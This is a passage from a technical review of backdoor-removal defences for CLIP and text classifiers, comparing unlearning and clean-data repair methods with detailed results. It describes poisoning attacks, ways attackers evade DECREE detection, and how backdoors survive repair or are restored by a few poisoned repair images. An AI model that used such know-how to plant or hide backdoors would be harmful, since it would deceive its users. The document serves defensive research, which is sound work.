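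The comparison for Blended on ViT-B/32 is not quite even, because TBAR lost 1.4 points more clean accuracy than ascent. But ascent had already lost 4.5 points, and the trigger still worked on three in four images.

With reconstructed triggers, TBAR reduced the smaller model's clean accuracy by an average of 3.9 points over the three triggers, compared with 1.5 points with the real ones. For Blended, the loss rose from 0.9 points to 5.8. When a reconstructed trigger is imperfect, the defender has to subtract more of the vector, including the part unrelated to the backdoor. The larger model lost almost no extra accuracy with reconstructed triggers, but the BadNets trigger still worked on 15% of images.

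That 15.28% also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. The repaired model's accuracy was 0.9 points above the floor, so the ten-step window probably ended the search. A longer window might have lowered ASR further, but the defender could not have known to use one. The floor is also hard to choose. Under the 98% floor used for the larger model, repairing Blended on ViT-B/32 could have lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and TBAR would have had to stop well before the setting that brought ASR to 0.90%.

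### Why BadCLIP is missing from the table

Abdelraheem and colleagues give no proxy results for BadCLIP because its designers had already shown that DECREE does not detect it. In Liang and colleagues' later BadCLIP++ experiments, DECREE's detection rate was 100% for Blended, 30% for BadCLIP and 10% for BadCLIP++.

An attacker can evade DECREE by making triggered images less alike. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attack's loss that pushes triggered images apart. The smallest pattern DECREE could then find measured 14% of the maximum, so the encoder passed as clean, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attack can hardly be both reliable and hidden from DECREE. However, BadCLIP usually evades DECREE and still works on nearly every image before repair.

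A defender may still be able to reconstruct a trigger for BadCLIP even when detection fails. DECREE has to find its pattern without knowing the target, and the search is easier for a defender who has worked out which class the attacker chose.

### InverTune: find the target first

InverTune, which Sun and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, has three steps, the first of which identifies the attacker's target. It uses 50,000 clean ImageNet images, which need not come from the attacker's training data.

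**Target identification.** The defender optimises a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change to the pixels that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without choosing which wrong answer it should give. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong answer is often the attacker's target. The defender compares how often the model predicts each class $y$ with and without the perturbation, and picks the class with the largest increase:

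$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

**Trigger inversion.** Next, the defender optimises a mask and a pattern, as in DECREE, but now aims them at the caption for $y_t$. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term pulls the altered image towards the target's caption and away from the captions of other classes. The next two keep the image's embedding and appearance close to the original's, and the last keeps the mask small. Raising the last term's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the success rate of the pattern recovered for SIG from 76% to 0.05%. But the defender can test the recovered pattern on the suspect model and adjust the weights if it rarely works.

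**Activation tuning.** The defender then compares the model's internal activations on clean images and on the same images with the recovered pattern. InverTune selects the layers whose average activations change unusually much, by more than one standard deviation above the mean over layers. Within those layers, it sorts the neurons into two groups by how much they respond to the pattern and trains only the more responsive group. In a ResNet-50, the search selected only the last of four stages, while in ViT-B/32 it selected two of the earlier blocks. The training loss is

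$$\sum_{i\in\text{critical}}\lVert a_i^{\text{clean}}-a_i^{\text{triggered}}\rVert^2+0.5\,\big\lVert \text{sim}-\text{sim}_{\text{orig}}\big\rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The second term keeps the similarities between clean images and their captions close to those of the model before tuning. The tuning takes 200 steps on a single batch of 64 images.

This last step differs from both ascent and TBAR. InverTune trains the model to respond to a triggered image of a dog as it responds to the same image without the trigger, instead of pushing triggered images away from the attacker's caption. This gives the model a correct response to learn, which should make trigger shifting less likely.

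### What InverTune achieved

Sun and colleagues planted six backdoors in a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, all targeting "mushroom". Five used the usual number of poisoned pairs. The sixth, BadEncoder, fine-tunes only the image encoder and uses a white square as its trigger. The middle columns show how many percentage points the perturbation added to the share of images classified as "mushroom" and as the runner-up class.

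| Trigger | Rise for "mushroom" | Rise for runner-up | ASR of real trigger | ASR of recovered trigger | CA lost (points) | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 39.9 | 23.3 | 87.73 | 83.73 | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Blended | 61.1 | 4.8 | 96.35 | 90.21 | 5.24 | 0.14 |
| SIG | 37.4 | 17.6 | 82.57 | 76.38 | 4.03 | 0.28 |
| WaNet | 26.4 | 26.0 | 96.18 | 90.81 | 3.88 | 0.09 |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | 0.6 | 80.13 | 75.58 | −2.74 (a gain) | 1.02 |
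| BadCLIP | 97.2 | 2.1 | 98.36 | 89.72 | 3.07 | 0.49 |

The abstract reports an average ASR reduction of 97.87% and a CA loss of 3.07%, but these figures are for BadCLIP alone and are in percentage points (98.36 − 0.49 and 58.32 − 55.25). The average ASR reduction over all six attacks was lower, at 89.88 points, mainly because the other backdoors were weaker to begin with. CA fell by 2.6 points on average, or by 3.7 points excluding BadEncoder, where the repair raised CA.

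Clean accuracy fell more on transformers. When Sun and colleagues repaired ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 models backdoored with BadCLIP, the attack success rate fell below 0.2%, but clean accuracy dropped by 6.1 and 7.0 points, respectively.

The recovered trigger need not be as strong as the real one. In one test, an attacker who knew the method trained the backdoor to resist inversion. The recovered pattern worked on only 63.5% of images, but the repair still reduced ASR to 0.01%. The pattern does have to activate the backdoor, not just produce the same wrong answer. When Sun and colleagues skipped the inversion and tuned the model with the perturbation from the first step, the average ASR across the six attacks was still 53%. For BadCLIP, adversarial images aimed directly at "mushroom" left an ASR of 33%, compared with 0.49% for the recovered trigger.

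InverTune could not identify the target of a very weak backdoor, planted with about 50 poisoned pairs among 500,000, but that attack worked only 1.3% of the time. When the model had four backdoors with different targets, three still worked on 21% to 23% of images after a first round of repair. A second round reduced the success rate of all four to below 2.4% and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.6 points.

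### The wrong target

InverTune's first step picks a target class, and every later step depends on that choice. Sun and colleagues measured this dependence by giving the method wrong targets for the BadCLIP model.

| Target given to InverTune | CA after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 55.25 | 0.49 |
| Agaric (a kind of mushroom) | 55.70 | 0.97 |
| Maillot | 55.99 | 49.38 |
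| Cardigan | 56.19 | 57.56 |
| Bee | 56.48 | 78.88 |

Mistaking a similar class for the attacker's target does little harm. This matters for WaNet, where "mushroom" beat "agaric" by only 192 images out of 50,000. Sun and colleagues argue that the method can also handle targets outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because the list will usually include a similar class. That is plausible for common objects, but less so for targets such as brands or people's names.

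They also offer a proof that the universal perturbation ends up having the same effect as the trigger. The proof assumes that the backdoor is the most efficient way to move any image towards a wrong caption, and that the perturbation can move images in that direction. The second assumption could fail for a perturbation confined to a small patch, which may not be able to imitate a trigger spread over the whole image.

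This happened when *GARD* tested InverTune on BadVision, a faint trigger optimised across the entire image, again with "mushroom" as the target. On ViT-B/32, InverTune's adversarial patch raised the share of images classified as "maraca" from 0.1% to 8.7%, but raised "mushroom" only from 0.3% to 1.0%. InverTune therefore picked "maraca" as the target, and the repair left an ASR of 55.70% while still lowering CA by 4.2 points.

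A controlled experiment in the same paper shows that the wrong target was enough to cause such a failure. The experiment used a BadCLIP attack with "banana" as the target. InverTune correctly identified "banana" when the trigger was the usual local patch, but chose "screen" when the trigger covered the whole image.

| Target used for the repair | CA after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
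| Screen (chosen by InverTune) | 54.59 | 72.62 |
| Banana (supplied by the researchers) | 54.59 | 3.45 |

Image-wide triggers do not always defeat InverTune, which handled Blended, SIG and WaNet even though they also cover the whole picture. BadVision and the modified BadCLIP differ from these because their designers optimised the image-wide pattern. *GARD* also reports worse results for InverTune where it found the right target. BadCLIP ended at 4.70% ASR on ViT-B/32 and 6.06% on ResNet-50, compared with 0.17% and 0.49% in the original tests. *GARD* proposes a competing defence, which gave its researchers less reason to tune InverTune carefully, but the difference is still a reason not to rely on the original figures alone.

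### A wrong proxy compared with a wrong real example

When a defender searches the training data and picks clean pairs to forget by mistake, clean accuracy usually drops. The version of ABL that Liu and colleagues adapted to CLIP used a mostly clean forget set and lost 11 to 12 points, although UBT lost only 0.57 points on a model that had no backdoor.

By that measure, a wrong proxy does little harm. Sun and colleagues ran InverTune on a clean CLIP model, where any target it picks is wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.56 and 0.67 points in two runs. On the backdoored models, a wrong target reduced accuracy no more than the right one did, and in the BadCLIP test it reduced accuracy slightly less.

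If the proxy is wrong, the backdoor still works after the repair, and the defender is unlikely to notice. An 11-point loss in accuracy shows up on any set of clean images, but in the "screen" experiment, clean accuracy was identical whether the repair had worked or failed. Testing the proxy again after the repair doesn't help either, because the model has just learned to ignore that particular pattern.

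A list of real examples is also usually only partly wrong. If half the selected pairs are clean, the other half still carry the attacker's trigger, so the forgetting step has some correct examples to use. In a proxy forget set, every image carries the same reconstructed pattern and the same presumed target, so a mistake in either one affects the whole set, and adding more images does not correct it.

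Two warning signs can appear before the repair. The first is a recovered pattern that rarely works, which suggests a wrong target or no backdoor. The patterns InverTune recovered worked on less than 0.2% of images on the clean CLIP model, compared with at least 75% on the backdoored models. The second is a narrow lead in the first step. On the BadVision model, "maraca" gained 8.6 points and the runner-up, "drake", gained 6.5. Neither sign would necessarily have helped with "screen", which the model predicted for 73% of images under the adversarial patch. A class that easy to reach would probably also yield a recovered pattern that works.

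A more promising precaution is to repeat the search for the target with perturbations of different shapes. In *GARD*, an image-wide perturbation raised the average probability of BadVision's true target by 30.6 points, while a local patch raised it by 0.03. For BadCLIP, the patch had the larger effect, 3.4 points compared with 0.1 for the image-wide perturbation. A defender who tried both shapes could repair the model for each class that stood out, but every extra round would reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

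## Comparisons with repair on clean data

Several repair methods only train the model further on clean data, without identifying what to forget. Unlearning needs more information, so it is worth using only if it removes more of the backdoor or preserves more clean accuracy.

### How the rivals work

CleanCLIP, the method of Bansal and colleagues, adds a second loss to the ordinary CLIP loss. It makes an altered copy of every image, for instance by recolouring or rotating it, and of every caption, by changing some words. It then trains the model to match each original to its own copy:

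$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ are the embeddings of the altered copies. The new loss compares images only with images and captions only with captions, so nothing in it ties the trigger to "banana". Bansal and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together on their small CLIP model with a BadNets backdoor. The CLIP loss alone left the attack success rate (ASR) at 99.8%, as expected if clean gradients are nearly orthogonal to the backdoor's. The new loss alone cut ASR to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy (CA) from 19.06% to 13.05%. Together, the losses gave an ASR of 10.46% and a CA of 18.10%.

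How well this works depends on whether the alterations resemble the trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, Findings of CVPR 2026) used simple patterns as triggers, such as coloured stripes or the word "Watermarked", instead of the usual random noise. On ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of a noise patch to 6.4% but left that of a striped patch at 86.8%. On a ResNet-50, adding stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations reduced the ASR of a striped overlay from 61.8% to 0.1%, but that of the text overlay only from 42.4% to 34.6%.

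RoCLIP was designed for training on data that may be poisoned, and researchers later adapted it for repair. At intervals it pairs an image with the caption in a stored pool that is most similar to the image's own, which should weaken the association between a poisoned image and its false caption. Liu and colleagues still measured an ASR of 63.41% for BadNets, which they attribute to the poisoning rate of 0.3%. That seems plausible, since a pool with more poisoned captions is more likely to supply another banana caption as the substitute. Singh and colleagues ran RoCLIP on the poisoned data, starting from the original CLIP, while Abdelraheem and colleagues list it among the repairs that use 100,000 clean pairs. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well clean-data repair can work.

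Singh and colleagues' own method, PAR (Perturb and Recover), pushes the model away from its poisoned state. It measures how far the clean embeddings have moved,

$$S_I=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2,\qquad S_T=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert T_j-T_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

and minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12(S_I+S_T)$. Each distance drops out of the loss once it exceeds 2.15. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08. The embeddings of ordinary images end up roughly at right angles to where they were.

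CLIP uses only the angles between image and caption embeddings. Rotating both encoders' outputs in the same way would preserve every angle, including the one between a triggered image and "banana". Such a rotation would satisfy PAR's loss but leave the backdoor intact. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee removal, which depends on the path training takes. On ViT-B/32, PAR cut the attack success rate to 0.1% for the noise patch but only to 50.1% for the striped one.

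*GARD* (Gradient-Guided Adversarial Representation Defense) proposes a method that creates trigger-like images without trying to identify the trigger. For each clean image $x$ it computes two altered versions, one with a faint change to every pixel ($x^g$) and one with a 32-pixel square pasted in the centre ($x^p$). Six optimisation steps make each alteration move the image's embedding as far as possible. GARD then trains the model to pull the altered images back:

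$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\frac{0.8}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[1-\cos(E(x_j^g),E(x_j))\big]+\frac{0.8}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[1-\cos(E(x_j^p),E(x_j))\big]$$

This step treats the clean embedding $E(x_j)$ as a fixed target, so the model can't reduce the loss by moving it. The two alterations work against different triggers. BadCLIP's ASR stayed at 99.84% without the pasted square, and BadVision's stayed at 36.63% without the image-wide change. With both alterations, the ASR of each attack fell below 1%.

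*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) describes EftCLIP, a method partway between unlearning and repair on clean data. It compares the objects that a poisoned CLIP predicts in an image with those that a segmentation model can locate. Objects that only CLIP predicts suggest a trigger. EftCLIP uses these mismatches to identify which labels the attack has affected, though not which examples caused the damage. It then fine-tunes on clean pairs chosen mostly from those labels.

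### Why BadCLIP resists clean fine-tuning

CLIP does not associate a patch of random noise with anything before the attack, so it has to learn the whole link from the patch to "banana". BadCLIP optimises its patch so that images carrying it already lie close to the target's pictures and captions. Singh and colleagues add that the attack is also designed to keep the poisoned weights close to the original ones. The model therefore changes less, which leaves less for later training to reverse. Clean training also preserves any features that the patch shares with real bananas.

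On the larger ViT-L/14, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the BadCLIP attack still worked on 73.63% of images after repair with CleanCLIP, which lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. TBAR, which was given the trigger, cut the attack's success rate to 0.14% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points.

Reports differ on how well BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP. The BadCLIP paper reports that a ResNet-50 still had an ASR of 89.6% after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with their own tuned settings and got 40.1%, with almost the same clean accuracy (53.8% against 54.0%). On ViT-B/32 they got an ASR of 19.6%. BadCLIP was harder to remove than a noise patch in all of these tests, but part of its reputation for being hard to remove comes from poorly tuned CleanCLIP settings.

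### Five repairs on the same backdoored models

*GARD* contains the broadest direct comparison. It planted six backdoors in each of two CLIP models and applied every repair to the same backdoored copies. Plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR used 500,000 clean web pairs, while InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images and GARD used 20,000. Each cell gives the ASR on ViT-B/32, then on ResNet-50.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | SIG | BadEncoder | BadCLIP | BadVision |
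|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.92 / 99.47 | 99.86 / 99.20 | 99.55 / 98.22 | 99.38 / 98.01 | 99.94 / 99.38 | 99.56 / 84.71 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.09 / 35.55 | 75.71 / 0.19 | 22.81 / 5.67 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 89.61 / 89.68 | 38.14 / 11.49 |
| CleanCLIP | 31.46 / 21.95 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 7.96 / 1.18 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 77.48 / 19.97 | 18.35 / 28.74 |
| PAR | 41.16 / 0.97 | 0.08 / 0.16 | 43.16 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 19.59 / 2.50 | 11.81 / 2.10 |
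| InverTune | 6.10 / 5.61 | 1.98 / 0.08 | 9.91 / 4.86 | 0.49 / 1.04 | 4.70 / 6.06 | 55.70 / 33.45 |
| GARD | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.88 / 0.45 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.63 / 0.05 |

GARD is the only method below 1% throughout. The ResNet-50 result for plain fine-tuning against BadCLIP looks like a copying error. Its clean accuracy is 56.99%, exactly the same as on the other network, while the other five ResNet-50 results for plain fine-tuning are between 54.5% and 54.9%.

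Averaged over the six attacks, GARD lowered CA by 1.0 point on ViT-B/32 and 3.3 on ResNet-50, while CleanCLIP lowered it by 5.8 and 4.8. This comparison overstates GARD's advantage, because GARD trains on labelled ImageNet photographs with captions of the form "a photo of a {class name}", which closely resemble the test. On the BadCLIP model, ordinary CLIP training on those photographs raised CA from 60.58% to 62.66%, while ordinary training on the web pairs lowered it to 56.99%. Full GARD ended at 61.01%, slightly above the backdoored model but 1.65 points below ordinary training on the same photographs. For BadVision, it ended 3.0 points below ordinary training on those photographs.

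*GARD* then reran the other methods on ViT-B/32 with its own 20,000 images. The attack success rate of BadNets rose from 31.46% to 99.79% with CleanCLIP and from 41.16% to 97.95% with PAR. With InverTune it hardly changed, at 7.91%. *GARD* concludes that the clean-data methods depend on large amounts of clean data.

The rerun changed more than the amount of data. If it kept the same batches of 64 and ten passes, CleanCLIP made about 3,100 weight updates instead of 78,000. It also trained on template captions instead of real ones. PAR needs few updates when the learning rate is high. Singh and colleagues repaired their models in about 1,200 updates, starting from a learning rate six times the peak that *GARD* used for PAR. PAR still did worse with less data in their tests, where cutting the pairs from 250,000 to 50,000 raised the final ASR of a striped patch on ResNet-50 from 42.4% to 76.8%.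 Even so, the rerun probably overstates how much the methods depend on data. It also reports only ASR, so it can't show how much of GARD's lead in clean accuracy comes from its choice of images.

All of these methods depend on the clean data being free of poison. When *GARD* added a single BadCLIP image with the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean examples, the ASR after repair rose from 0.82% to 19.03%. Two such images raised it to 68.68%, with almost no sign of the problem in clean accuracy. PAR did better in a test with a different trigger, where the ASR after repair was 10.7% with 50 poisoned pairs among 250,000. Taking "clean" data from the same source as the poison is therefore a serious risk.

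### BadNets on ViT-B/32 across four studies

That comparison does not include UBT or TBAR, so they can be compared with the clean-data methods only by combining results from different studies. Most of these studies test ViT-B/32 with a BadNets patch. The "before" and "after" columns give CA, then ASR.

| Repair | Tested by | Before | After | CA lost (points) | Data used for repair | What the defender has |
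|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBT | Liu and colleagues | 62.61 / 80.92 | 61.51 / 0.00 | 1.10 | 500,000 pairs searched, about 71 selected | Poisoned training set and a clean CLIP |
| TBAR, real trigger | Abdelraheem and colleagues | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 2.41 | 1,500 triggered pairs | Trigger and target |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | Abdelraheem and colleagues | 61.69 / 84.48 | 60.29 / 0.33 | 1.40 | Clean images with a recovered pattern | Clean images |
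| InverTune | *GARD* | 60.03 / 99.92 | 57.29 / 6.10 | 2.74 | 50,000 ImageNet images | Clean images |
| CleanCLIP | Liu and colleagues | 62.61 / 80.92 | 58.95 / 14.6 | 3.66 | Clean pairs, number not given | Clean pairs |
| CleanCLIP | Abdelraheem and colleagues | 61.69 / 84.48 | 51.41 / 4.11 | 10.28 | 100,000 clean pairs | Clean pairs |
| CleanCLIP | Singh and colleagues | 59.6 / 89.9 | 55.1 / 6.4 | 4.5 | 250,000 clean pairs | Clean pairs |
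| CleanCLIP | *GARD* | 60.03 / 99.92 | 54.91 / 31.46 | 5.12 | 500,000 clean pairs | Clean pairs |
| PAR | Singh and colleagues | 59.6 / 89.9 | 55.5 / 0.1 | 4.1 | 250,000 clean pairs | Clean pairs |
| PAR | *GARD* | 60.03 / 99.92 | 54.66 / 41.16 | 5.37 | 500,000 clean pairs | Clean pairs |
| GARD | *GARD* | 60.03 / 99.92 | 59.36 / 0.10 | 0.67 | 20,000 labelled ImageNet images | Clean labelled images |

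The InverTune row comes from *GARD* because Sun and colleagues tested BadNets on a different encoder.

Such a table has limited value for comparing methods, because results for the same method vary widely. The four CleanCLIP rows share an encoder and nominal attack, yet their final clean accuracy ranges from 51.41% to 58.95% and their attack success rate from 4.11% to 31.46%. This spread in clean accuracy is larger than the gap between UBT and three of the four CleanCLIP runs.

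### Why CleanCLIP's results differ

Most of the difference in clean accuracy probably comes from how hard each team trained the model. Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for their small models, but 250,000 pairs and a rate ten times lower to repair OpenAI's CLIP. The second recipe lowered CA by 1.4 points on a ResNet-50 and left an ASR of 17%. Abdelraheem and colleagues applied the small-model recipe to OpenAI's CLIP, and CA fell by 10.28 points. Liu and colleagues write only that they followed the original set-up, which could mean either recipe.

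Singh and colleagues varied the settings while keeping the model and data fixed. They used a ResNet-50 backdoored with a striped patch. Before repair, the model had a clean accuracy of 57.6% and an attack success rate of 99.8%.

| Learning rate | Passes | Batch size | CA after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 256 | 55.5 | 89.1 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 256 | 53.0 | 62.3 |
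| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 256 | 49.8 | 16.8 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 512 | 54.6 | 79.3 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 10 | 256 | 49.7 | 33.0 |

Tripling the learning rate cut the ASR by 72 points and CA by 5.7. Every change that removed more of the backdoor also lowered CA more, so two teams can report very different results just because they chose different trade-offs between the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP works by moving the weights far from their original values, and that its extra loss contributes little. Abdelraheem and colleagues' results for BadNets fit this. Plain fine-tuning with the same settings reached the same CA as CleanCLIP, 51.41%, and cut the ASR to 13.72% without the extra loss. Blended is a counterexample. In *GARD*, plain fine-tuning left its ASR at 75.71% on ViT-B/32, while CleanCLIP cut it to 0.12%.

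The run in *GARD* ended with the highest ASR even though it had the most data and by far the most updates, so training effort can't explain the result. The patch is a likelier cause. *GARD* uses a plain yellow square in a fixed corner, while Abdelraheem and colleagues and Singh and colleagues use a square of random noise in a random position, though all of them call their patch BadNets. A yellow square probably behaves more like the stripes that CleanCLIP failed to remove. This would also explain PAR's two results, because the 41.16% in *GARD* is close to the 50.1% that Singh and colleagues found for stripes. PAR's lower learning rate in *GARD* may have contributed.

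The models also differed before any repair. Singh and colleagues planted their backdoor with more training passes than Liu and colleagues and at ten times the learning rate. Even the untouched CLIP's score differs by 0.65 points between two of the studies. Differences of a point or two between rows from different studies therefore mean little.

### What naming buys

Comparisons within each study are more reliable. UBT ended with 2.6 points more CA than CleanCLIP on the same BadNets model, and TBAR with 7.9 points more. Both also left a lower ASR. TBAR's lead is larger only because CleanCLIP lowered accuracy so much in the TBAR study. TBAR itself lost more accuracy than UBT, so its larger lead doesn't show that it is the better method.

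Abdelraheem and colleagues point out that TBAR needs less than 2% as much data as the clean-data methods. This doesn't show that the examples to forget are easy to identify, because TBAR's 1,500 pairs carry the attacker's trigger, and a defender who can make them has already solved the hardest part of the problem. Their version with a reconstructed trigger is a fairer comparison, because the defender has only clean images. It still beats CleanCLIP comfortably, at least for BadNets and with that recipe.

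Clean fine-tuning lowers accuracy even when the model has no backdoor. Liu and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to an unpoisoned CLIP, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points, from 62.69% to 59.38%. On a model backdoored with BadNets, it fell by 3.7 points. PAR lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet-50 from 59.6% to 54.3%. So most of the accuracy loss from these methods comes from retraining the whole model on other data rather than from removing a backdoor.

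GARD complicates the case for naming what to forget, because it does as well as UBT on BadNets without naming a trigger, target or poisoned pair, even allowing for its favourable choice of images. Like the unlearning methods, it trains on images that activate the weakness. Ordinary CLIP training on GARD's clean images left BadCLIP at 99.90%, and adding the images with the optimised square brought it to 0.31%. The defender seems to need inputs that affect the model as the trigger does, but these need not come from the attacker. Adding adversarial images is not enough by itself, however. Conventional adversarial training, which has no fixed clean embedding to return to, left BadNets at 54.03% and BadCLIP at 76.58% on ResNet-50.

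None of the four studies compares UBT with TBAR directly. Liu and colleagues published a year before TBAR existed, and the October 2025 version of the TBAR study leaves UBT out. Singh and colleagues test neither method, nor does *GARD*. A fair test would plant one set of backdoors and give both methods the same pairs, for instance the 71 that UBT selects. TBAR could learn its task vector from those pairs as easily as from freshly triggered ones. This would separate the effect of the forgetting step from that of the search for pairs, which is not possible with the published numbers.

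### What ImageNet accuracy leaves out

People use CLIP for much more than ImageNet classification, and a repair can do more harm on other tasks. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' tests with BadNets, CleanCLIP lowered accuracy on CIFAR100 by 15.5 points, about 1.5 times its loss on ImageNet. RoCLIP lowered CIFAR100 accuracy by 23.1 points, and TBAR left it unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that CleanCLIP lost only 3.4 points on CIFAR100, so the loss there also depends on the recipe.

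The ranking can reverse on retrieval. *GARD* repeated its ViT-B/32 tests on retrieval and used 20,000 image-caption pairs from the web for its own method, because ImageNet has no real captions. Averaged over the six attacks, GARD lost 3.8 points and CleanCLIP lost 1.6. For SIG, GARD lost 7.7. GARD's small loss on ImageNet therefore does not extend to retrieval, although CleanCLIP had 25 times as much data. Singh and colleagues' tests on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained with a different loss, show a similar difference between the two tasks. With a striped patch, PAR and CleanCLIP ended within 0.1 points of each other on ImageNet, but PAR lost 10.6 points on retrieval and CleanCLIP lost 4.6.

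The backdoor can also survive in retrieval when its success rate on ImageNet is low. After PAR, BadCLIP in the *GARD* tests worked on 19.59% of ImageNet images but 99.34% of the time in retrieval. In Singh and colleagues' own results, the success rate of an overlay of faint triangles fell to 15.9% on ImageNet, yet the target still appeared among the top five retrieved captions for 91.5% of triggered images. A place in the top five is easier to reach than first place, which explains some of the gap. But the top-five measure is the relevant one for search engines, because they show users several results.

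Liu and colleagues found the same problem in classification. On the datasets where UBT removed the backdoor almost completely, CleanCLIP left it working on 91.01% of images in CIFAR100 and 50.27% in CIFAR10, but 8.40% in Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. UBT made the model forget pairs that carried the actual trigger, which seems to have helped wherever the trigger appeared.

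## Tests for what remains after the attack success rate falls

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero after a repair means one trigger pattern no longer produces the attacker's chosen answer. That pattern may now cause some other wrong answer, or another pattern may still produce the attacker's answer. The repair may also have weakened the backdoor just enough to pass the test, so that a little further training restores it. Researchers have tested for all three problems, but mostly in small image classifiers and text models rather than in CLIP.

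### Accuracy on triggered inputs and on the target class

The simplest addition to ASR is triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly. It needs a reference point, because adding a trigger also damages the input. A patch hides part of a picture, and some attacks on text rewrite the whole sentence, so even a model with no backdoor makes more mistakes than usual. Chapagain and colleagues therefore retrain a model without the poison and report

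$$\Delta_{\text{TACC}}=\left|\text{TACC}_{\text{retrained}}-\text{TACC}_{\text{repaired}}\right|$$

where TACC is triggered accuracy. A value near zero means that the trigger disturbs the repaired model about as much as it disturbs one that never learned it.

Neither number shows which wrong labels the model still assigns. If it mislabels 100 triggered images and the wrong labels are scattered over many classes, the trigger still causes errors but doesn't steer the model toward one class. If all 100 get the same wrong label, the trigger has a new target. Counting how often the most common wrong label appears would distinguish the two cases.

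ASR can also fall because the repair has damaged the target class. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) therefore reports accuracy on clean images of that class separately. In the usual CLIP test, overall clean accuracy (CA) would barely show this damage, because bananas are only 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A model that no longer recognised any of them would lose at most 0.1 points.

### Trigger shifting in text classifiers

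Zhao and colleagues found that gradient ascent can give a trigger a new target in text classifiers, and they developed a restrained version called Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA). Chapagain and colleagues compared their own method, TICU, with RGA, plain gradient ascent and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a related but more stable method. Their comparison covered 45 combinations of five language models (66 million to about 7 billion parameters), three datasets and three attacks.

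The examples below are all film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, and the attacker wants the model to label them "positive". AddSent inserts a fixed phrase, and HiddenKiller rewrites the review with an unusual sentence structure. The label flip rate is the text equivalent of the attack success rate (ASR).

| Model and attack | Repair | Label flip rate | Triggered accuracy | Triggered accuracy of retrained model |
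|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, HiddenKiller | NPO | 5.96 | 66.89 | 78.99 |
| LLaMA-2, HiddenKiller | TICU | 19.96 | 79.35 | 78.99 |
| BERT, AddSent | RGA | 3.61 | 84.85 | 89.40 |
| BERT, AddSent | TICU | 11.51 | 90.44 | 89.40 |

The flip rate covers only negative reviews, so it misses errors on positive ones. On LLaMA-2, NPO had a much better flip rate than TICU, but its overall accuracy was 66.89%. If half of the test reviews are positive, the model repaired with NPO called about 60% of the triggered positive reviews negative, which means the trigger now pushed predictions toward negative instead of positive. This reversal was probably much stronger in some runs than in others, because accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. The model repaired with TICU misclassified about 20% of each kind of review, which is close to a clean model's error rate on the rewritten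 reviews.

So trigger shifting can happen even with two classes, though only to inputs that really belong to the attacker's class.

Across the 45 combinations, TICU came closer than its strongest rival to the retrained model's triggered accuracy in 30, but it had the lower flip rate in only 17, so which repair looks better depends on the measure. Some backdoors survived both repairs. For example, when the HiddenKiller attack was used on Mistral with news articles, the flip rate was still about 69% after either repair. Chapagain and colleagues also relied on an automatic detector to find the poisoned examples, so the detector's errors may have caused some of TICU's failures.

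### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that the attacker's trigger is only one way of reaching a backdoor. A network reduces an image to a much shorter list of internal features, so many different pixel patterns can produce nearly the same features. They describe the trigger's effect as a direction in feature space,

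$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

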